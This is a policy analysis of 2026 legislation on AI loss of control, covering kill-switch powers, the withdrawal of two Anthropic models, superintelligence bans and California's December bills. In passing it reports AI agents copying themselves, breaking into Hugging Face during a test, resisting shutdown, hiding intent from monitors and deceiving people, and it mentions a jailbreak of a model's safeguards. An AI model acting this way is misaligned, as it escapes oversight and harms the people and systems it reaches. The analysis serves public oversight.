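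All five texts probably cover the self-copying agent, but for different reasons. The EU Code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have covered it before it reached the hospital. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that a week's work was too little to mean that control had been lost. That argument would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the harm would be reportable under both texts as a catastrophic risk that had materialized if more than 50 of the injuries were serious and a court treated them as a single incident.

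The AI Kill Switch Act is again the least certain to apply, because its harm threshold covers deaths and economic damage but not injuries. Sixty injured patients would not meet it unless the disruption also cost $100 million. Otherwise, the case would have to qualify through the agent's behavior. Copying itself without permission is close to one of the bill's examples of an unintended goal, and any interference with a shutdown order would be a separate ground.

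### Whether the concept is too vague for law

Critics can cite these disagreements as proof that loss of control is too vague a concept for legislation. Companies need to know what they must report, and a regulator could use an undefined term to pursue companies it dislikes. American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, though they tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses than in criminal laws. Stix and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, also warn that without a clear definition, people could "cry wolf" over minor events and make the public more skeptical of the real threat.

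The usual reply is that law often relies on open standards. Negligence law requires "reasonable care" without listing what a careful person does. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade", which would cover almost every contract if courts took it literally, and judges have spent more than a century deciding which contracts it bans. American regulations even use the phrase "loss of control". Drone pilots must make sure that their aircraft would pose no undue hazard if they lost control of it. Nuclear regulators require a report within 24 hours when a company's loss of control of radioactive material causes, "or threatens to cause", exposure above a set dose.

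Stix and colleagues rightly found that such rules from other industries give the phrase too many different meanings to supply a definition for AI. But the nuclear rule's approach is more useful than a definition, because it ties an open-ended phrase to a measurable result. It also covers near misses, since the result only has to be threatened. A law for AI could similarly require a report whenever a developer can't reliably direct or stop a model and this threatens a specified amount of harm. People would still argue about what counts as a threat, but they would no longer need to decide whether every agent that fails to follow instructions is out of control.

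The comparison with negligence and antitrust law is weaker than it looks, because those standards became clearer through public court cases. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, and they would be under the FRONTIER Act too, so one company would learn little from another's decision to report. Courts also judge negligence after the event and with time to think. A developer might have 72 hours to decide whether it has lost control of its own model, and it would have an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

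Vagueness is the main defect of only one of the three federal bills, the FRONTIER Act. Congress could fix it with a definition, a few examples and a clear power for the Under Secretary to update them. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is fairly clear but far too broad for anything except research and testing. The AI Kill Switch Act's test is clear enough in principle, but applying it requires evidence about a model's goals that investigators may be unable to get. The EU's definition avoids that problem because it concerns people's ability to direct, modify and shut down a model, which engineers can check without first determining its goals.

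## Legal powers to shut AI systems down

Premise 2 holds that people may fail to stop an AI system in time. The most direct legal remedy is to ensure that there is a working way to stop the system and a person with the authority to use it. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut systems down but left the decision to use it to the developer. Later bills would give the federal government a say in that decision. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic without any such law.

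### SB 1047's full shutdown

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and unmodified copies, but only those "controlled by a developer". The requirement would therefore not have covered copies that outsiders had downloaded or stolen.

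The bill also required developers to describe in their safety protocols when they would shut a model down. It let them choose those conditions and gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. Because fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat, a developer that never built an off switch might not have been fined until then.

Another clause covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down the machines running that customer's models. This would have given a second company the ability to shut the models down, which could help if the developer refused to act or didn't realize that its own agents were causing trouble. The fine for a first violation was at most $50,000, which is very little for a company of that size.

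### The AI Kill Switch Act step by step

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

Lieu's bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. This definition excludes companies that only publish weights for download, as well as startups with a powerful model and few customers. CISA would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available.

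A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated approach for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident:

- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling one of its capabilities
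- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The government can give orders only after the Secretary determines, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk isn't enough, although one supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, described the bill as if it were. The order must be proportionate to the incident.

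A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what it did), tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress. The duty to preserve evidence is sensible, but it begins only with an order, so it would not have saved the message board that OpenAI erased in early July.

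The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it.

Most violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, the smallest covered company would lose the equivalent of a year of qualifying revenue in 25 days.

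### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

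CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic cut off all its users that evening because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, adds that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the government did not include its own evidence in the letter.

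The Commerce Department allowed some American organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Public access to Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for research.

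The episode showed that the government can stop a model quickly when one company runs it on computers the company controls. Anthropic withdrew the models within hours, but the public did not regain access to Fable for 19 days.

Export law was a poor fit because it controls who gets a technology, in this case by nationality, which had little to do with the flaw Amazon had found. An American criminal would have been just as dangerous as a foreign one. Lieu's office said Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Export law also gives companies fewer ways to challenge a decision, because Congress exempted most actions under the main export control statute from the usual rules for reviewing federal agencies in court.

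The suspension had side effects well beyond the two models. Security teams that used Mythos to find flaws lost access to it, as did any would-be attackers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

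The June case tested the government's power to stop a model, but not the loss-of-control argument. The fear was that people would misuse Fable, which had not escaped or defied anyone. Lieu's office nevertheless says that the Kill Switch Act addresses the problems behind both this case and the Hugging Face break-in. That is doubtful, because a researcher finding a way around a model's safeguards isn't among the incidents the bill covers, and its exclusion for structured testing may also rule out the break-in.

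### Anthropic's draft bill

On June 10, two days before the directive, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block AI models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal covered models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". After the directive, the company repeated that governments should have this power, but said it should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

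By October Anthropic was asking for a much narrower power. Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

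Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, which would presumably rule out suspension orders like those proposed in California's AB 1.

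| Power | Who decides | What must happen first | When a court is involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | The developer | The conditions in its own protocol | If the attorney general sues |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern | After the order, with limited review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | After the order |
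| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the order |

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. This is only partly fair, since the court would already have to examine that harm to decide whether the risk was catastrophic. More seriously, he thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. Hashim adds that the outside evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could not set standards for them, though he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures.

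In a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies" and said that it represented the June proposals. But the October test is harder to meet, because a significant risk need not be imminent. The company later conceded that its wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published new principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

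A company that had just lost its two best models overnight would understandably want a judge involved, but the draft's requirement that harm be "imminent" would be hard to meet. Most evidence about loss of control is inconclusive. Commerce would have to prove that a particular disaster was about to happen, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified at any point, because nothing suggested that $1 billion in damage was close.

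The same disagreement has held up a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cites a report that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources in September as saying that no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

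### Whether a shutdown would work

Released weights are the clearest limit on these powers, because no order can delete the copies on other people's computers. The same is true of stolen weights and of a system that has copied itself to servers nobody has found, which is when people would most want to shut it down. Regulating hardware is a partial remedy, because the largest models need a lot of specialized equipment, and its owners can be required to shut it off. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters took this approach. The Kill Switch Act covers a hosting company only if it earns enough from the model. Neither would reach a data center in a country that refused to cooperate, or a model small enough to run in someone's office.

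Shutting a system down can also do harm. If a hospital uses a model to manage its wards, or a utility uses one to balance its grid, the shutdown may be more dangerous than the fault. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act would require CISA to do the same. Graduated measures help, because slowing a model or disabling one function may be enough. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, which the directive didn't affect. But a fallback works only if the hospital or utility has prepared and practiced it, which the Kill Switch Act wouldn't require because its duties fall on AI companies.

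An AI system may cause harm before anyone knows which system to shut down. A government shutdown order could not have protected Hugging Face in July, because nobody knew which company to send it to until after the attack had ended. Even then, OpenAI needed nine more days to stop every version of the research model.

This is a good argument against relying on emergency orders, but it makes the duty to be able to shut a system down look more useful. A developer that had practiced stopping its models and kept a list of where each one was running would not have needed those extra days. If OpenAI had stopped the test when its staff noticed the message board on June 27, it could have prevented the break-in and the July 19 attacks on its own systems. Even a late shutdown prevents whatever the system would have done next.

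The political objection is that a government could use its power to stop dangerous models to punish companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. It would prefer that developers voluntarily let the government test new models a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. A recent dispute makes the worry reasonable. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. No evidence ties that dispute to the June directive, which followed a real report from Amazon, but the government has put so little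 of its reasoning on record that outsiders can't rule out a connection.

A hostile administration could exploit weaknesses in the Kill Switch Act. Any concealment of an action from a monitor, however trivial, counts as a covered incident, and current models conceal actions often enough that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. An order could also require the company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The Act offers real protection by requiring orders to be proportionate and allowing the company to go to court, but an order stays in force while the company appeals unless the court pauses it.

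Supporters can answer that the government already has this kind of power and used it in June, with fewer safeguards than the bill offers. The administration's later system for reviewing new models is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and the government has not published its terms. A statute with written criteria would be an improvement only if it replaced these improvised powers. Anthropic's draft is better on this point than the Kill Switch Act because it would bar every other agency from suspending a model, whereas the Act would leave export controls available for that purpose.

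Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an order take effect at once but expire within days unless a judge confirmed it. Similarly, a federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days. Under a rule like that, the government could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but it would have had to justify the order to a judge before the end of the month.

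## Proposals to ban or limit AI that people might not control

Some legislators want to intervene before companies build an AI system that nobody could stop, because a power to shut down AI systems is useful only while they can still be shut down. In September 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and a third announced a plan to ban AI that improves itself. In December, California legislators introduced bills to slow down AI research and to let the state suspend dangerous models.

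### The extra premise behind a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, use reported losses of control over AI to argue for a ban on superintelligence. A September 3 announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the Hugging Face break-in and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI escaped human control and hacked other companies. Casar concludes that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control".

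The four premises of the public safety argument are not enough to justify a ban. OpenAI regained control of its agents in July, and a government can respond to accidents of that kind by requiring reports, finding the faults and tightening the rules. Justifying a ban also requires the premise that companies may soon be able to build a system that people could never bring back under control, and that no test would reveal this in time. Otherwise, a government could wait and learn from a failure that people could recover from, or require a reliable test and allow the systems that passed it.

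Even a small probability of failure matters when the failure is permanent. If each new frontier model carried a 1% chance of an irreversible loss of control, the chance of at least one such loss after 20 models would be about 18%. At 0.01% per model, it would be 0.2%. The argument can therefore hold even if disaster is unlikely, but it needs some estimate of the odds, because people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any technology. Experts' estimates are too far apart to settle the matter.

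Critics can dispute both parts of the premise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to learn from smaller failures, and developers did improve their monitoring and containment after the incidents of 2026. But those fixes worked on systems that people could still stop, so they are weak evidence about systems that people couldn't stop. Evaluators may also get better at testing, but they are finding it harder to measure what the newest models can do, and the attack on Hugging Face came from inside a test.

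The premise that AI beyond human control is a public safety risk supports a ban that lasts until developers can show that they would keep control. Even if fully accepted, it gives little reason to make the ban permanent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Sanders and Casar changed their description of what they wanted to ban. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a two-part definition on September 3, but the announcement released with it used different words. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text of the bill they introduced on September 23.

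| Version | Compared with people, the system must | Or it must be able to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary, September 3 | "match or exceed" them "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
| Announcement, September 3 | "surpass human intelligence" | overthrow governments, or do dangerous things such as subverting shutdown commands |
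| Bill, September 23 | exceed their cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying a system that met the definition. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan says means any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The largest models had already reached that level by early 2024. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

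According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. Removing those capabilities may be beyond current methods, because the department could believe it had fixed a model that had only learned to hide its intent, as one did in OpenAI's experiment with penalizing written reasoning.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

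Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

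### Whether the ban would cover existing models

A model that equals people at programming, translation, mathematics and legal research could meet the wording of the September 3 summary even if it fails at many other tasks, because "a broad range" is less than "most". The summary also doesn't specify which humans a model must equal. A current model can match an ordinary adult on a very wide range of written tasks, but matching the best specialist in each field is much harder.

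Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Brockman had a commercial reason to praise the product, but a prosecutor could still have quoted him. The defense could have pointed to the uneven abilities that Bengio and colleagues and METR found in current models, but the summary's wording allows for some gaps in ability. Read literally, the summary would have required the new department to supervise the destruction of chatbots millions of people use every day. The sponsors evidently didn't intend this, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

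The introduced bill's definition is narrower because a system must outperform people in most domains. Existing models probably fall outside it if the comparison is with experts, but there is no agreed list of domains. Models would compare better with people on a list of examination subjects than on a list of jobs, many of which involve months of work with others. This uncertainty matters more in a bill that imposes prison sentences than in one that requires reports.

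Nobody can safely test the other part of the definition, whether a system is able to disempower humanity, by letting it try. A regulator would have to test smaller abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and judge whether together they would be enough. The summary's word "undermining" would also have made the definition easy to meet, since a system that could flood an election with convincing lies might undermine a government without coming close to ruling one.

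Another clause could cover existing models, however superintelligence is defined. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify their own functions. Current models deceive people, and several developers could not rule out that theirs would help novices make biological weapons. Stan, however, describes self-modification as only a warning sign for the department to watch for. On that reading, the clause would restrict far less and make more sense.

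### Khanna's plan and a British bill

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban a process rather than a level of ability. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC in late September, when he had not yet introduced the bill. The bill would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. This proposal is closer to what the extra premise supports than the Sanders–Casar ban is.

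Under Khanna's plan, an agency would license both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report to the agency. Developers would need extensive liability insurance before they released a model. Khanna said he had based the plan on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, rather than on requests from AI executives.

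Employees who disabled safeguards, logging, containment or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Evaluators often have to switch off safeguards, as OpenAI did for its July test, so such a rule would need a careful exception for testing. Otherwise, the law could punish the people who look for dangerous capabilities. But a broad exception would excuse the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

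Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. The threat of prosecution would be unlikely to deter a developer who didn't expect the disaster, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court left to hold the trial. The licensing rules would do more to prevent such a disaster because they apply beforehand.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. Its prospects depend heavily on the government, which controls most of the House of Commons' time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's December article *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

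### When coding becomes self-improvement

Ben Lorica, a data scientist who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training program. He distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction is sound, but real research falls between the two.

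Few people would call it recursive self-improvement if an engineer asked an agent to fix a slow piece of training code, checked the repair and used it to train the next model. Nearly everyone would use the term if a thousand agents designed the experiments, ran them, chose the best results and trained a successor that then took over their jobs. An intermediate case is a company whose agents run a hundred experiments overnight and recommend a change, which an engineer approves in the morning.

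If the engineer's approval exempts the work from the ban, companies will keep someone to give that approval, and human oversight may be only a formality. If it doesn't, the ban could stop much of the research that leading developers now do with AI. The first case can also turn into the last gradually, with no single step that seems to cross a limit.

A law could avoid some of these problems by regulating things an inspector can measure, such as how much computing power goes into research and how soon a new model may take part in it. California's SB 27 does this.

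### California's December bills

Legislators introduced several AI bills in Sacramento on December 7, the first day of the session. One group of proposals includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). AB 1 and SB 27 have drawn more attention. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both.

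**AB 1**, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis that endorses both bills, AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. Developers would have to assess and address such risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

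This would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses, including its reliance on companies' own summaries for information about internal models. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have taken the message board more seriously than the on-call staff did, but only if someone had told the evaluator about it. A loose definition of self-improvement would also do less harm here than in a criminal ban, because it would first require the developer to assess a risk.

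**SB 27**, by Senator Josh Becker, would directly limit the pace of research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised Secure AI Project on it, describe its two main mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Both would begin on April 1, 2027, and would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

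One proposal is to cap the share of a company's computing power that may go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage. If it were 50%, a company with 100 units of computing power that used 80 for research would have to cut back to 50. But if it doubled its data centers, it could use 100 units for research, more than it did before the cap. The company could also do more research than a rival with the same machines and fewer customers, since the rival would have less use for the other half. Capping the share is therefore an awkward way to limit research whose danger depends on the total computing power it uses. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the rate of progress, which might help.

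The other mechanism is a waiting period. For some time after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. With a three-month wait, a model finished on May 1 could not help to build its successor until August 1. The wait would apply to each generation, however fast the research became. A late safety fix that altered the weights would restart the wait, so a developer in a hurry might leave it out.

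Lorica doubts that putting a model into public use for a waiting period would reveal the dangers of giving it access to its developer's own research tools. This is a good objection to proposals that depend on public release for evidence. But SB 27 doesn't require a release, and its delay would give people time to test for those dangers.

Lifland and colleagues think that the bill could, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. Their largest worry is that models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. Companies could therefore do their research with small models, or let startups do it for them. Each company would also choose how to measure its computing power, and no independent party would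 have to verify the figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

The start date may also be later than planned. A California law normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds of each house agree to treat it as urgent. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek reported that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it.

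### Enforcement and competition with China

To enforce a ban based on a computing threshold, regulators would have to find the computers. A cluster that SB 1047 defined as large could, at full speed, perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so regulators could not assume that only a few very large projects would reach the threshold. Smaller training runs would also become more dangerous as training methods improved. Regulators would have to monitor data centers and chip sales, and rely on employees to report secret work. The threat of prison might encourage engineers to refuse illegal orders, but it would have no effect on a laboratory in a country without the same law.

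Opponents most often argue that if the United States stopped and China continued, Americans would face the same danger and lose their influence over it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

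A better reply is that a country wins the race only if it can control what it builds. If the extra premise behind a ban is true, a Chinese superintelligence would be as dangerous to the Chinese government as to everyone else, so Beijing would have its own reason to hold back. This reply works only if Beijing accepts the premise. A government that put the chance of losing control at 2% might take the risk in return for a decisive military advantage, especially if it expected its rival to take it. Both countries could then prefer a joint ban to a race and still be unwilling to stop first.

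Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors visit bases and confirm that each side had destroyed them. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But an inspector can count the chips in a building without knowing what they are computing, and the same chips can be used to serve customers one day and to train a forbidden model the next. Verification would require access to the machines' records or equipment that monitors how the chips are used. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", which would be a first step.

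How much a slowdown would hurt the United States also depends on how far ahead it is. If American companies lead by a year, a six-month delay wouldn't put China in front. Trump's claim that the country leads "by a lot" therefore weakens the case against a short delay. It does little to support the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed length and could outlast any lead. Both federal plans would use export controls to slow China during negotiations, though the controls could make an agreement harder to reach.

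### What governments have promised each other

Governments said a great deal about human control of AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of it created an enforceable duty.

The United States and China came closest to discussing a joint limit. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front* says that Trump spoke afterward of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary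 Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

China's domestic position is more detailed. A national standards committee issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework lists AI escaping human control as a risk, and the revision added preventing this as a principle. This is some evidence that Chinese officials would not dismiss the danger. But the framework is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

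Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", wording that lets each signer opt out. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

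On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A secretary-general can't require governments to do this, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to press for it.

A week later Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so countries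 would still need to pass national laws to give the compact force.

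## Whether legislation is the right response

A person can believe that AI systems may escape human control and cause a disaster, and still oppose new laws. If courts can already deal with careless developers, or if developers will be careful anyway, premise 4 is false. Even if the premise is true, a particular law may regulate the wrong things, hurt the wrong companies or give too much power to whoever enforces it. Most of these objections date from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, but the events of 2026 provide much better evidence for judging them.

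### What existing law can do

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that courts and consumer protection agencies can deal with most harms from AI under existing laws. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 support him. In one, California's attorney general sued OpenAI less than four months after the company announced the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so he didn't need a statute about AI.

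The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its own investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Less than two weeks later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

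The FTC's powers are broad. A business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Because the injury only has to be likely, the agency can act before anyone suffers it. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. The ban on deception also discourages companies from promising to monitor their agents, because a company that fails to monitor them has deceived people only if it said it would. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring safety frameworks that can be enforced under consumer law.

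The penalties are hard to predict. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misled customer separately, the total could reach billions of dollars. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. A developer worth $10 billion stands to lose the same amount whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

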